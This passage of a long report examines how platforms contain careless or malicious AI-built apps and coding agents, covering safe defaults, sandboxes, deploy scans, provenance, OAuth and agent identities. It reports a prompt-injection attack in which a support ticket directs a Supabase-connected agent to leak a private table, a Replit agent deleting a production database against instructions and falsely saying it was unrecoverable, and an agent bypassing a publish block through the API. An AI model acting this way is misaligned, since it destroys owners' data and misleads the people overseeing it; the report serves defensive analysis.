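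This setting has several advantages as a control on careless software. Supabase doesn't need to read the application's code, look at the records or guess what the application is for, so it can't flag honest projects by mistake. The setting adds almost no overhead per table, and most careless makers will never know it exists. It also applies however the table was created, because Postgres rejects the request.

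The default does not stop malicious software, because someone who runs a phishing page also has reason to protect the stolen card numbers.

### What the new default leaves open

Supabase had good reason to leave the old grants on existing tables, since withdrawing them would have broken many working applications overnight. But a table left open in 2025 stays open until somebody fixes it. New projects arrive so quickly that those created under the new default may soon outnumber the older ones. Even so, many new databases are experiments that nobody keeps, while an application that has been running for a year is much more likely to hold real people's records.

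The warnings may not reach the right person, either. Supabase emails project owners and administrators. If the clinic's manager made her tool with Lovable Cloud, she has no Supabase account, so the email presumably goes to Lovable. Even if she received it, she couldn't follow its instructions about grants and schemas without asking the agent.

A less obvious weakness is in the error message. When a request fails because a grant is missing, the reply names the role and includes the command that would fix it. For a visitor who hasn't signed in, Supabase's example is:

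```sql
GRANT SELECT ON public.your_table TO anon;
```

Supabase included the command so that an agent can fix the error instead of leaving the application broken. But suppose the clinic's agent is building the page that shows free appointment times, and the page requests the whole appointments table before the patient has signed in. The request fails and the agent runs the suggested command. The page now works, but if row-level security is off, anyone can read the name and appointment of every patient. The decision to open the table was explicit, as Supabase wanted, but no human made it.

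Supabase tells developers to treat the grant, row-level security and the policies as a unit, and it offers a "skill", a set of instructions that an agent can load, which includes the grants. A capable agent may well follow that advice. But the error message shows only the grant, which is enough to make the page work, and an agent told to do that may stop there.

Even in this bad case, the clinic is better off than before. The suggested command lets strangers read the table but not change or delete anything, whereas the old default allowed all three. The command can also leave a written grant, which Supabase points out people can review and search for. A later check could then list every table that has a grant to `anon` and no row-level security. The old system left no written grant to find, because each table came with the permission already in place.

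A stricter version could refuse any grant to `anon` while row-level security is off. This would stop the clinic's agent from opening the whole table with one command, although the agent could still add a policy that is always true. The platform could also ask a person, in words that require no knowledge of databases: "Anyone on the internet will be able to read your patients' names. Is that what you want?" The bakery would find the question tiresome, since its price list is public, and people who see too many such questions stop reading them. Asking might work if the platform did so only for tables with columns such as names, email addresses or dates of birth.

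The default also has gaps that changing the error message would not close. It covers only the Data API, so it doesn't protect an application whose own server connects directly to the database. Supabase has published commands that restore the old behaviour for customers whose applications break, and an agent with administrator's rights could run them. In reference monitor terms, the control is hard for software to bypass, but an agent with enough authority can still tamper with it.

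The six counts can't show whether the change has reduced the number of open databases. UpGuard published in September, and Crissy Field's data end in the same month, before the October 30 date for existing projects. Crissy Field's sample covers some months in which new projects were already getting the new default, but its totals combine those projects with older ones. Cornelißen concludes that little had changed overall since Helm's study in May, as one would expect if most of the open tables were old.

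A fair test would compare tables created shortly before a project switched with tables created shortly after, counting how many in each group a stranger can read. Supabase could do this from its own settings without reading any records. Counting the new grants to `anon` made within a minute or so of an error message would also be useful, since it would suggest how often agents simply follow the message.

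### Private until the owner decides otherwise

For open applications, the corresponding default is to keep a newly published application private until its owner chooses to make it public. Researchers told Axios that some of the app builders instead made applications public unless the user changed the setting.

The companies answered that users have a choice. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, said that users decide whether an application is public or private and can change it at any time "with a single click". This is a fair point about blame but a weak one about safety, because the default determines the setting for everyone who never checks it. If changing the setting takes only one click, applications could start private and users could publish them just as easily. Dor Zvi, who runs Red Access, doubts that training users could replace safe defaults: "I don't think it's feasible to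 educate the whole world around security."

Zvi compares the problem to Amazon's S3, a file storage service on which companies including Verizon left sensitive data open to the public. According to PPC Land, many people in the security industry partly blamed Amazon, whose settings made the mistake easy. When thousands of customers make the same configuration mistake, it's reasonable to suspect that the settings are partly at fault.

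Private publishing would help most with tools that people make for their colleagues. The exposed applications that Axios checked included several of these, such as an internal record of clinical trials and a bank's financial information. Like the Supabase default, private publishing addresses careless software but does little about malicious software, because somebody publishing a fake bank page will just make it public. It can also fail with honest users if the only other setting is "public", since an employee who wants to send six colleagues a link to a sales dashboard may then open it to the whole internet.

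Cloudflare's design for companies' internal app builders puts the company's own sign-in system in front of every application, so a visitor has to pass it before reaching any code that the agent wrote. If the agent builds a staff rota without a sign-in page, employees can still open it with their usual account and outsiders can't. An app builder for the general public can't copy this completely, since a family or a football club has no staff sign-in system, but it could at least let owners share an application with a list of email addresses.

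### Keeping the code in a box

The other way to avoid judging code is to limit what it can reach, so that bad code does less damage. A sandbox is an environment in which a program runs without access to the machine around it or to other customers' programs. Cloudflare's design uses containers to give the agent a complete working environment, and a lighter type of sandbox that starts almost instantly and suits short scripts. Published applications run separately from one another, and the platform can give each one its own database or file store. An application can use only the resources the platform has explicitly attached to it.

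This kind of isolation prevents a criminal's application on the same platform as the clinic's booking tool from reaching the patients' records. It also limits the damage from mistakes. Agents might write both a lunch-ordering app and a payroll app for a company. If the apps have separate databases, a security flaw in the lunch app doesn't expose anyone's salary.

Sandboxing does much less for the people an application serves. The clinic's patient records are inside the sandbox with the code, and the page has to be able to fetch them. If the access rules are missing, anyone else can fetch them the same way. Every database in UpGuard's count could have been perfectly sandboxed and still been exposed. A phishing page also works just as well in a sandbox, because its victims come to it.

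#### Limits on outgoing connections

Isolated code can still do harm if it can contact any address on the internet. In Cloudflare's design, an application's outgoing web requests go through a platform component, and an administrator can list the destinations to allow or block. The clinic's tool might need to contact only its email provider and its database. With only those allowed, the platform would refuse the connection if a third-party library added by the agent secretly tried to copy patient records to an unknown server. The same limit could stop an agent from contacting a service nobody had approved, so it helps against both unauthorised actions and malicious code hidden in a legitimate application.

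Deciding which connections to allow is the hard part. Cloudflare's design is for a company whose administrators know roughly what their staff's tools should connect to, but an app builder with millions of customers doesn't know this about their applications. It could start each application with no outgoing connections and let the agent request them one at a time, but, as with Supabase's grants, it is unclear whether anyone other than the agent would consider each request.

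Even a well-chosen list doesn't prevent every data leak. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) discusses an attack devised by the security company General Analysis. In the attack, a coding agent is connected to a Supabase database through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to other tools. A developer asks the agent to list the latest support tickets. One ticket, written by an attacker, tells the agent to read a private table and post the contents as a reply on the same ticket. The agent is using `service_role`, which bypasses row-level security, so the database allows this. The attacker then opens the ticket and reads the reply.

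Willison calls the combination that makes this possible a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and some means of sending data out. Removing any one of the three stops the attack. But a list of permitted destinations wouldn't have helped in this example, because the data leaves through the support page, which the application needs to work. Giving the agent read-only access would have stopped at least this version of the attack.

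#### Credentials outside the code

Agents sometimes write a secret key directly into an application's code, where anyone who gets a copy of the code can use it. Under Cloudflare's design, the clinic's tool would send a request to its email provider without a key. The platform would intercept the request, check its destination, add the key from a separate store and pass the request on. Because the code would not contain the key, an agent could not publish the key with it by accident, and a thief could not find the key there.

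The application can still use the key, though. If a faulty update makes the application send each reminder fifty times, the platform will attach a valid key to all fifty requests. Cloudflare's design limits how long an application can run and how many further requests it can make each time somebody calls it, which would interrupt an endless loop. But a small clinic could email all its patients by mistake without coming close to a limit designed for busy websites.

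#### Separate databases for testing and real use

Separating test data from real data protects against unauthorised actions more than the other forms of isolation discussed here. Software teams have long kept a development database for experiments apart from the production database that customers depend on, but early app builders often gave the agent a single database for both.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was trying out Replit's agent, reported on X that it had deleted his production database after he had told it not to change anything. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent also told Lemkin, falsely, that the data could not be restored. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied that the deletion was unacceptable and that Replit had begun to separate development and production databases automatically.

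Lemkin had already given the right instruction, and the agent had ignored it. Separating the test and production databases protects production data even if the agent disobeys, because the agent can delete only test data. This protection fails if the agent has a credential for the production database, perhaps because the owner pasted it into a request to save time.

The same arrangement would have prevented the accident imagined earlier, in which an agent tests a repair by emailing every patient on the clinic's books. If the development database held only invented patients and addresses, no real patient would get the email. But invented data is often too tidy to reveal the fault the agent is trying to fix, so developers like to test on a copy of the real data. Neon's branches make such copies quick and cheap. A copy protects the original from deletion, but it contains the same names and contact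 details, so an agent that emails everyone in it will still reach real patients. It also gives the clinic a second set of records to protect, in a place where people tend to be less careful.

Separating the development and production databases protects real data only until the agent's work is deployed. If the agent has decided that a column of old appointment notes is unnecessary and removed it from the development database, deploying the new version may also remove the column from the production database, which holds years of real notes. The clinic could recover them from a backup if somebody noticed the loss before the platform deleted the backup. To prevent the loss, the platform would have to inspect the agent's changes before deploying them.

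## Checks at deployment and shutdown afterwards

A deployment check is a test that software must pass before a platform will run or publish it. Even a simple check could catch the loss of the clinic's old appointment notes by comparing the database before and after the change and listing what would disappear. Lovable now makes its agent wait for the owner's answer before taking a step that is hard to undo, such as deleting data. The clinic's manager can answer a question about her own notes without understanding databases.

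Few faults are this easy to explain to an owner. For other faults, the platform has to judge the software. Safe defaults and isolation mostly let it avoid doing so.

### Scanning code before it goes live

Secret keys for well-known services follow recognisable patterns, so a repository host can search every change for them. GitHub can refuse a change that contains a key, whether a person or an agent wrote it. App builders that store the code themselves have to search it themselves. Replit's *Project Security Center* describes a light check that looks for keys and common insecure patterns in the files Replit's agent has just changed, while the agent is still building.

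Known flaws in third-party libraries are also easy to find, since a scanner only has to compare version numbers with a public catalogue. Choosing which to mention is harder because there are so many. Lovable raises a security finding only for flaws rated critical, and it leaves out some of those because they can't affect its applications or because attackers seem unlikely to use them.

Missing access rules need more careful checks. According to *Lovable Vulnerability Explained*, by Lovable's competitor Superblocks, Lovable's first scanner in April 2025 reported whether a table had row-level security but not whether the rules worked, so a policy that gave everyone access would have passed. Lovable's current checks also look for such policies. They have run automatically before each publication since June 2026, and Lovable (2026) says they take 10 to 15 seconds, compared with several minutes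 for the old scan.

This quick scan doesn't look for mistakes in the application's own logic, which can be just as serious. In February 2026 the entrepreneur Taimur Khan examined an educational app that Lovable hosted and featured on its own site. *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*, in The Next Web, reports that the app's sign-in check was reversed, so it gave strangers full access and blocked people who had signed in. The app exposed 18,697 user records. Opening it once as a stranger and once as a signed-in user would have revealed the fault. Lovable's agent can now create temporary test users, with the owner's approval, in applications that use Lovable's built-in sign-in, so the company has most of what it would need to run that test routinely.

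When the scan finds a critical problem in an application with Lovable's built-in back end, the owner can ask the agent to fix it or publish anyway. Lovable's *What happens if I publish with critical findings?* advises against publishing, but Lovable prevents it only in workspaces (the shared accounts of teams and companies) that have a blocking setting turned on. Administrators control this setting, which is on by default only in new Enterprise workspaces. So Lovable could detect the hole in the clinic's appointment book, and the manager, who has patients waiting and has never heard of row-level security, could still publish the application with one more click.

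Lovable recently extended the block to publishing from chat, from Slack, and through its API and MCP server. Before that, an agent could bypass the block by publishing through the API.

### Findings that depend on the owner's intentions

Nobody means to put a payment company's secret key in a public web page, so a scanner can report the key without knowing anything about the application. The platform can often confirm with the payment company that the key still works.

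With an open table, a scanner has to guess, because the bakery's price list and the clinic's appointment book can have identical settings.

Lovable lets the owner make the final decision on security findings. According to Lovable's *Security view*, an owner can dismiss a finding as intended, as an acceptable risk or as wrong, and the finding is then removed from the count of open problems. The agent and the scanner keep a record of the answer. In Lovable's own tests, this reduced the number of ignored findings by about 20%. The figure doesn't show whether the scanner had learned which tables were meant to be public or had stopped reporting real faults because owners kept dismissing them.

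The choice of audience also gives some indication of intent. If an application is open only to colleagues, Lovable's more thorough scan lowers some findings from "critical" to "warning" if people must sign in to reach the faulty code. This is sensible for a staff rota, but if the owner later opens the rota to the public, the finding stays a "warning" until somebody reruns that scan.

### AI models as reviewers

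A language model that reads the whole application can better infer what the owner intended. In the clinic's case, it could detect that the open table contains appointments and that every other page requires patients to sign in. Lovable's thorough scan, an AI review of this kind, covers sign-in, permissions, payments and the handling of private data. It took 2 to 4 minutes at the June launch, while later documentation gives 3 to 13. The scan is free. Enterprise customers can schedule it, but otherwise somebody normally has to start it, so the clinic's manager would have to know that she needed it.

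*ANT-2026-Y9HESEM8 · supabase/supabase*, an entry in Anthropic's public list of flaws found by its AI, is an example of what such a review can catch. It concerns an AI assistant in Supabase's dashboard. Before sending data to OpenAI, the server checked whether an organisation had agreed to share it, but not whether the project it was about to read belonged to that organisation. Data from a customer that had refused could therefore reach OpenAI. A stricter check for projects with American health data ran only in the browser, where a user could bypass it.

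A search for known patterns would probably miss this flaw, because each line looks reasonable and the fault is in how two of them fit together. However, the AI found it by reading the code, and according to the entry, nobody had yet reproduced it on a running system. One good find also doesn't show how many similar flaws the reviewer missed or how many false alarms it raised. Lovable announced that its scanning had become more accurate but gave no error rates. A model that reviews an application it wrote may also repeat its own misunderstanding.

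Testing a suspected flaw with a real attack reduces false alarms. Lovable's customers can pay Aikido, a security company, to have AI agents send hostile requests to their running applications, and each reported flaw comes with an attack that worked. The agents can still miss flaws.

### False alarms and the case for blocking

Suppose an app builder scans 100,000 applications, of which 5% are dangerous. The scan catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. All these numbers are invented.

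- Of the 5,000 dangerous applications, the scan catches 4,500 and misses 500.
- Of the 95,000 others, it flags 4,750.

The app builder now has 9,250 alarms. Slightly more than half are false because harmless applications far outnumber dangerous ones, as in the earlier example of rare frauds.

How the company should handle the 9,250 alarms depends on how owners respond. Assume that 40% of owners who get a justified warning fix the problem before publishing. Assume also that the company could run a slower second check on flagged applications, which confirms 95% of the true alarms and clears 90% of the false ones. An AI agent might do this check by attempting a real attack, or a human reviewer might do it, like those at app stores.

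| Response | Dangerous applications that go online | Harmless applications blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the owner | 3,200 | 0 |
| Block every flagged application | 500 | 4,750 |
| Check again, then block | 725 | 475 |

The second check lets through 225 more dangerous applications than immediate blocking does, but it avoids blocking 4,275 harmless ones. It also examines only 9,250 applications instead of 100,000, so the company can spend more time on each.

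Immediate blocking may still be reasonable before an application first goes online, because a mistake does little harm then. If the clinic's agent can add the missing rule in two minutes, the manager is delayed only briefly and no patient notices. Lovable gives each user ten free fixes, each available again after 24 hours, so the price of fixes shouldn't be much of an obstacle either. The bakery, however, needs some way to overrule the scanner, because a "fix" would hide its price list from customers.

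A false alarm does much more harm once people rely on an application. Blocking the clinic's tool on a Monday morning would leave patients unable to book, whether or not the finding was correct. A company could therefore justify blocking a new application on weaker evidence than it would need to shut down a running one.

### Signed records of how software was built

A scan is useful only if the code that passes it is the code that runs. Somebody with a stolen password could get a clean version through the scan and then deploy a different one. Provenance, a signed record of where software came from and how it was built, guards against this swap.

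Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes a system that refuses software without such a record. Borg runs programs across Google's machines, and the check exists mainly to stop a single employee, or someone using that employee's account, from reaching users' data alone. By default, a change goes through these steps:

1. An engineer other than the author reviews the change and approves it.
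2. An isolated build system turns the code into a program and signs a record of the source code, the libraries and the build settings. The record includes a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone alters the program.
3. Someone asks Borg to run the program. Borg's controller checks the record against the policy for that service, even if the person asking has every right to deploy.
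4. If the program complies, the controller issues the certificate that it needs to identify itself to other services. Otherwise Borg doesn't start it.

Google also checks running programs at least once a day, because policies change. If a program no longer complies, Google notifies its owners and leaves it running. In an emergency, an engineer can override the deployment check by giving a reason, and the system logs the code and alerts the central security team. Without this override, a fault in the check could prevent Google from repairing an outage.

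Google put the main ideas into an open specification, SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), and sells a similar control to cloud customers. That product has an emergency override, which Google's *Deploy only what you trust* calls "breakglass". The payments company Block built its own version for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software in containers. Block's *Kube Policies BinauthZ* explains that Kubernetes will run any image (packaged program) it is given, regardless of who built it or whether anyone reviewed it.

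An app builder could adopt much of this easily. Google found that having one standard way to store, build and deploy code made the change simpler, and Lovable and Replit already have that for most customers. They lack a second engineer to review the code, so at the clinic an accurate record would show that an agent wrote the code and nobody read it.

Such a record could still be useful if the host's rules took it into account. Google sets looser requirements for services that don't handle sensitive data. Similarly, a host could accept unreviewed code for a lunch-ordering page but require a thorough scan for anything that stores patient records. The host would need to know which apps store sensitive data, and the owner might not disclose this.

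Provenance is no evidence that software is safe or honest, since even a phishing page can have a flawless build record. Google also acknowledges that outside code often doesn't get the same review as its own. The most serious web flaw of 2025 was in outside code that many applications shared.

### React2Shell as a test of speed

React is a popular library for building web interfaces, and Vercel maintains Next.js, a framework that uses it. On December 3, 2025, the React team disclosed a flaw, called React2Shell, that let an attacker run code on a vulnerable server with a single request and no password. The flaw had the maximum severity score of 10. Applications that used an affected version were exposed however carefully they were written.

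Vercel's *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell* says the company contacted AWS, Google, Microsoft, Cloudflare, Netlify and others before the vulnerability was announced, so that every major platform had some protection ready. The main protection was a web application firewall, which inspects incoming requests and drops those that look like attacks. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* says the company set its firewall rules to block by default for both free and paying customers.

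Cloudflare saw attempts to exploit the flaw within hours of the disclosure, and attack code was public by December 4. By December 11, Cloudflare's rules had matched 582 million requests. Not all of these were criminal attacks, since several of the most common labels on the requests were the names of security teams or their scanning tools.

#### What the filters missed

A filter has to recognise an attack without running it, so attackers try to disguise the text it looks for. Vercel offered $50,000 for each new way round its firewall, and researchers found 20. One was to encode the attack repeatedly, so that a filter that decoded twice would miss an attack encoded three times. Vercel released 20 updates in the first 48 hours of the programme and cut its average response time per finding from two hours to thirty minutes.

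Vercel also added a second defence inside running applications, covering 96% of the platform's traffic, which blocks the step that turns an attacker's text into working code. Its logs record any attack that gets past the firewall, and Vercel concludes from them that the firewall was highly effective. These logs are better evidence than the firewall's count of 6 million blocked attempts, because that count leaves out the attacks that got through. But Vercel doesn't publish how many attacks reached the second defence, and the logs don't cover the period before it was in place.

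The company's advice to customers at the time was more cautious. Vercel's *React2Shell Security Bulletin* (2025) told anyone whose application was online and unpatched at 1 p.m. Pacific time on December 4 to replace its secret keys, and warned them that they couldn't be sure whether someone had broken in.

#### Refusing vulnerable versions

Vercel refused new deployments that used vulnerable versions of Next.js, and so did Netlify, as Gualtieri describes in *Netlify's ongoing response to React2Shell*. This check depends only on the version number, so it doesn't require guessing at intent and should raise almost no false alarms.

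The deployment check did not protect applications already online. Customers who upgraded their main site could still be exposed, because older deployments remained available at their own addresses. On December 8, Vercel urged customers to restrict access to those deployments as well.

Vercel began adding the patch automatically to existing projects in v0, its AI app builder, and gave owners a button to fix published applications sooner. The clinic's manager could press that button, but she would have little use for instructions on upgrading Next.js. An ordinary host can filter requests or refuse a deployment, but an app builder can also have its agent repair the code.

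The platforms protected a very large number of applications within hours, including many whose owners had probably never heard of React. Moving that fast was risky, and Cloudflare caused an outage that same week while changing its filter to deal with the flaw. The platforms' head start depended on the discoverer, Lachlan Davidson, reporting the flaw instead of selling it.

Filters have since become a routine first response. When React and Vercel disclosed another group of flaws in May 2026, Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026) reported that existing rules covered some of them. In October, Vercel's *Security Bulletins* announced a filter for attacks on two flaws in the programming language PHP. Both companies still told customers to upgrade.

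### Warning owners and restricting live applications

Lovable automatically scans an application when its owner publishes it. An application that went online in March 2026 and hasn't changed since may never have had this scan, which is a good reason to keep checking applications after publication.

Companies with many applications have tools for this. Lovable's Security center, available to Business and Enterprise customers, ranks a company's projects by urgency and identifies those without an owner. Replit lets administrators notify project owners in bulk and take badly exposed projects offline immediately (Replit, 2026). An administrator who finds an open sales dashboard can ask the colleague who made it whether it should be public. The clinic has no such administrator, so if the manager ignores a warning, only the app builder or another supplier can step in.

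Reports from outsiders don't always lead to action. Khan told Lovable about the educational app through its support channel, and The Next Web reports that the company closed his ticket without a reply. Handelsblatt received its first tips about open Lovable databases in August 2026 and asked Lovable about them. Cornelißen reports that the company called the open databases an industry-wide problem.

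In November 2026, Lovable's head of security proposed a firmer approach of notifying owners, setting a deadline and restricting applications left unfixed. There is no sign so far that Lovable has adopted it. Neither the newest entries in its changelog, as of November 29, nor its security documentation from early December mentions restricting live applications over security findings.

The proposal would give honest owners time to object, but a deadline alone doesn't separate true alarms from false ones. Suppose the 9,250 alarms from the earlier example concern live applications. If 40% of the careless owners fix the fault and half of the wrongly flagged owners explain themselves, 2,700 dangerous applications and 2,375 harmless ones remain at the deadline, so nearly half of the restrictions would still be mistakes. The company would need to run the second check before restricting anything,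 and give owners a quick way to appeal afterwards.

A platform could also restrict part of an app instead of shutting it all down. For the clinic, Lovable could refuse strangers' requests to the appointments table and leave the opening hours and phone number online. That might stop online booking for a day, but patients could still call.

The deadline should depend on what is exposed. Two weeks may be fair for an outdated library that nobody is attacking, but it's far too long for a table of passport numbers, which a stranger can copy in minutes. Under EU data protection law, a European owner may also have to report a leak of personal data within 72 hours of learning about it. A platform's warning could start the 72-hour period, so the platform should state clearly in the warning what strangers could read.

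#### Phishing pages

A deadline makes no sense for phishing, because the person behind a fake bank page would use the extra time to collect more card numbers. The host has to remove the page as soon as it has good evidence, preferably before anyone visits.

Security scans do little to catch phishing pages, which can have perfect access rules and no known flaws. A host could look for pages that show a bank's name or logo and ask for a password, though a student's design exercise might do the same. The host can be more confident that a page is phishing if the bank confirms that the page isn't its own, or if the same account has published five similar pages that morning.

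To judge whether Lovable's removal of the phishing sites that Red Access found is working, one would need to know how long such pages stay online and how many people enter their details before removal. Removing 1,000 pages achieves little if they have already collected their victims' details. An agent can also rebuild a deleted page in minutes, so the host should close the account and search for copies under other names.

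#### Software that chooses its actions while running

Some applications contain an AI agent of their own. The clinic might add an assistant that reads patients' messages and moves their appointments. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) points out that inspecting the code can limit what such an agent can do but can't determine what it will choose to do. Checks on its components can also go out of date, for example if someone replaces a library with a compromised version the next day.

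They propose checking each action before it takes effect and including a kill switch, which the system checks every time the agent requests permission to act. Switching the agent off stops its next action, even if its credential is valid for another hour. Both work for a company that sells such a system, and their paper describes its design without measuring results. The drawbacks they acknowledge include a delay on every request and an agent that can't do anything when the checking service is down. The clinic's assistant couldn't move an appointment during an outage, but the checks would also stop it from emailing every patient unless a rule allowed it.

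## Permissions for running software

The host runs the checks described so far, so the clinic's booking tool would avoid them if it moved to a host that doesn't scan applications. The tool would still need permission from Google or Microsoft to access the manager's email. An identity platform can limit software by controlling access to outside data the software needs, without seeing its code or knowing which machine runs it.

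So far the tool has only sent reminders. Suppose patients keep replying with messages like "Can't make Thursday, sorry", and the manager asks her agent to make the tool detect these cancellations. The tool now needs permission to read her mail, which is a much larger permission than sending reminders.

### How the tool gets into the mailbox

The manager could give the tool her password, but *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists several problems with this. The tool would have to store the password, typically as plain text, and could do almost anything she can do, with no time limit. To shut the tool out, she would have to change the password, which would also shut out every other application that uses it. Anyone who broke into one of those applications would get the password and all the data it protects.

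OAuth, the standard that Hardt edited, replaces the password with a token that carries limited permissions. With Gmail, the exchange works like this:

1. The manager, her agent or the app builder registers the tool with Google. Google issues an ID for the tool and a secret that proves the ID is genuine.
2. The tool sends the manager's browser to Google with its ID and a list of scopes. A scope is a short string that names a type of data and what the software may do with it. For example, `gmail.send` covers sending messages and `gmail.readonly` covers reading them.
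3. The manager signs in on Google's own page, which shows the tool's name and the permissions it wants. She clicks "allow". The tool never receives her password.
4. Google sends her browser back to the tool with a code. The tool sends Google the code and its own secret, and Google returns an access token. The token never passes through the browser, where other software might copy it.
5. The tool attaches the token to each request for mail, and Gmail checks that the token is valid and covers the request. If the tool tries to delete a message with a read-only token, Gmail refuses.
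6. The access token expires, typically after an hour or so. To get a new one, the tool uses a refresh token, a separate credential that it sends only to Google's sign-in servers. The new access token can have the same permissions or fewer.
7. The manager, an administrator or Google can revoke the permission at any time, after which the refresh token stops working.

An access token the tool already holds may keep working for a while after step 7. Some services look up every token when software presents it. Others issue tokens that carry a signed statement of what they allow, and a server can check that statement without finding out whether the token has been cancelled.

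Gmail meets two of the requirements for a reference monitor. The tool can't reach the mailbox without a token, and nothing the agent writes in the tool's code can change what the token allows.

Under Hardt's definition, the software asking for access can run anywhere. The booking tool could be on Lovable, on a rented server abroad or on a laptop under the reception desk, and revoking its permission would still cut it off from the mailbox. The effect on an application depends on how much it needs the data. The clinic's booking page would still work without reminders, but a tool that only summarises the manager's inbox would stop working. Revocation can't recover messages that a tool has already copied.

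Google can disable a single clinic's tool if each tool has its own registration. If an app builder connects all its customers' tools under one registration, Google sees one application with perhaps 100,000 users, and disabling it would cut off all of them.

### Google's review of applications that read mail

Google sorts scopes into three levels. The examples below come from Nango, which sells software for connecting applications to services like Gmail.

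| Level | Examples | What Google normally requires |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensitive | The user's email address, files the user picks | No review, though developers can ask for one |
| Sensitive | Sending mail, most calendar access | Verification |
| Restricted | Reading mail, most access to Drive and Chat | Verification and a security assessment |

The cancellation feature would therefore move the clinic's tool from the sensitive level to the restricted one. Google's *Restricted scope verification* requires a developer to explain why narrower scopes wouldn't be enough, and to submit a video showing how a user grants access and what the application does with the data. If the application can reach the data through a server, an outside assessor approved by Google must also examine the application's security at least once a year. Developers have a reason to avoid this process, since it can take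 several weeks and an agent could write the feature in an afternoon.

Google lets many applications run without verification. It exempts those for personal use with fewer than 100 users, those still in testing, and those used only by members of one organisation. Users of a small unverified application have to click through a warning, but users of an internal one don't see it. The 100-user limit applies over a project's whole lifetime, so a developer can't reset it by removing old users.

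Google will probably never review the manager's tool if she is the only person who connects a Google account, even though the clinic may have 3,000 patients. The exemption is reasonable if harm grows with the number of mailboxes an application can read, but her one mailbox contains messages from thousands of patients, and app builders make one-off tools like hers very easy to produce. The warning is also unlikely to stop her, because it is about trusting an unknown developer and she made the tool herself.

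### When an administrator has to agree

In a company account, an administrator can make the decision instead of the employee. This matters because companies often don't know what software their staff have made. Zeltser's *Security Governance at the Speed of Vibe Coding* cites a 2026 Retool report in which 60% of respondents had built software outside their IT department's oversight in the past year. Retool sells tools for building such software, so its respondents may build more than most people. Zeltser points out that when one of these applications connects to internal company data, the company controls the sign-in, wherever the application runs.

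In Google Workspace, an office suite for organisations, administrators can trust an application, block it or limit it to certain data. If an administrator restricts access to Gmail, Google revokes the tokens of applications that the administrator hasn't approved. By default, though, employees can connect any third-party application to services that the administrator hasn't restricted. Details of a new application typically appear in the administrator's list 24 to 48 hours after an employee authorises it, and by then it could have copied that employee's whole mailbox.

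Google's *Authorize unverified third-party apps* recommends trusting applications that an organisation has built in-house. This was sensible advice when programmers built those applications, but it now also covers a dashboard that a sales assistant made with an AI agent.

Microsoft has chosen a stricter default. Its work accounts were once much like Google's, and a user could give an application access to their own mailbox. Under Microsoft's *Upcoming Secure by Default Settings Changes for Exchange and Teams APIs* (2025), third-party applications need an administrator's approval to access mail or Teams chats, unless the organisation has set its own policy. Microsoft had already announced a similar rule for files, because employees' approvals could expose too much of an organisation's content, and in 2026 it announced an extension to contacts and tasks.

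Applications that employees had approved before the mail change kept their access, much as old tables at Supabase kept their grants. Microsoft's rule also depends on the administrator being someone other than the person requesting approval. In a small clinic, the manager would probably be approving her own request.

### One credential for a person, a program and an agent

The manager, the booking tool and the agent that built it may all act on the clinic's data. The easiest arrangement is for all three to use the manager's credential, since it already works everywhere.

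Suppose that 3,000 patients receive an email at 2 a.m. cancelling their appointments. The log shows that the manager sent it, but she was asleep. The tool may have misread a reply, or the agent may have been testing a repair. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that when an agent uses a person's credential, every later log attributes the action to that person. The manager also can't stop only the software responsible, because revoking the credential would stop both the tool and the agent, and would lock her out just when she needs to write to 3,000 people.

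Separate credentials would make the cause easier to find and would limit what each of them could do:

| Who or what acts | What it needs | What stops if someone revokes its credential |
|---|---|---|
| The manager | The appointment book and her mailbox | Her own access |
| The booking tool | Appointments, patients' replies and permission to send reminders | Bookings and reminders |
| The coding agent | The code and a test database | Repairs and new features |

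The booking tool's credential is a workload identity, which belongs to a running program and is separate from any person's identity. OAuth already gives the tool its own token, but this doesn't help if the agent uses the tool's token to test a repair.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include traceable identity and least privilege (giving software only the access it needs) among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Companies are far from following them. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. Each organisation counts equally in these percentages, however many agents it runs.

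### Credentials for programs and agents

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for giving programs their own identities. When a program starts, the system that runs it checks facts the program can't choose, such as which machine it is on and which service account it uses. The system then issues a short-lived certificate, which the program presents when it connects to another service. No one has to put a password in the code, and an operator can cut the program off by not renewing its certificate.

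In their review of standards for agents, Otsuka and colleagues rate SPIFFE as ready for production but note that it authenticates "the container and not the content", so a valid certificate doesn't mean the program will behave well.

Google Cloud bases its agent identities on SPIFFE. Each agent gets a certificate that lasts 24 hours and renews automatically. Google ties the agent's access tokens to this certificate, so a thief who copies only a token can't use it elsewhere. When an agent acts for a person, the logs show both identities. A replacement agent gets a new identity even if it has the same name and code, and an administrator must grant its permissions again.

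Separate identities don't help much if their default permissions are too broad. VPN Central's *Vertex AI Agent Engine default permissions exposed a path* describes how researchers extracted the credentials of a service account that Google attached to customers' agents, and found they could use those credentials to read files elsewhere in a customer's project. Google responded by updating its documentation and encouraging customers to use agent identities.

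Microsoft Entra Agent ID organises agents with blueprints, which are templates for creating agents of the same type. If a chain of 40 clinics creates an assistant for each clinic from one blueprint, each assistant has its own identity, but disabling the blueprint prevents all 40 from signing in. This is useful in an emergency. However, agents can also inherit permissions from a blueprint, so an administrator who approves too many may give them to all 40 assistants. Microsoft also lets companies assign a human sponsor to each agent and transfer the role automatically when the sponsor leaves.

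Microsoft identifies agents in its sign-in logs, but its log of requests to Microsoft Graph, the main interface to its customers' data, still lists them as applications or users. An investigator has to compare the two to tell which requests came from agents.

Both products are mainly for organisations with administrators and cloud accounts. The clinic's manager would benefit only if her app builder set up something similar for her, and she probably wouldn't know whether it had.

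### Delegation that narrows at each step

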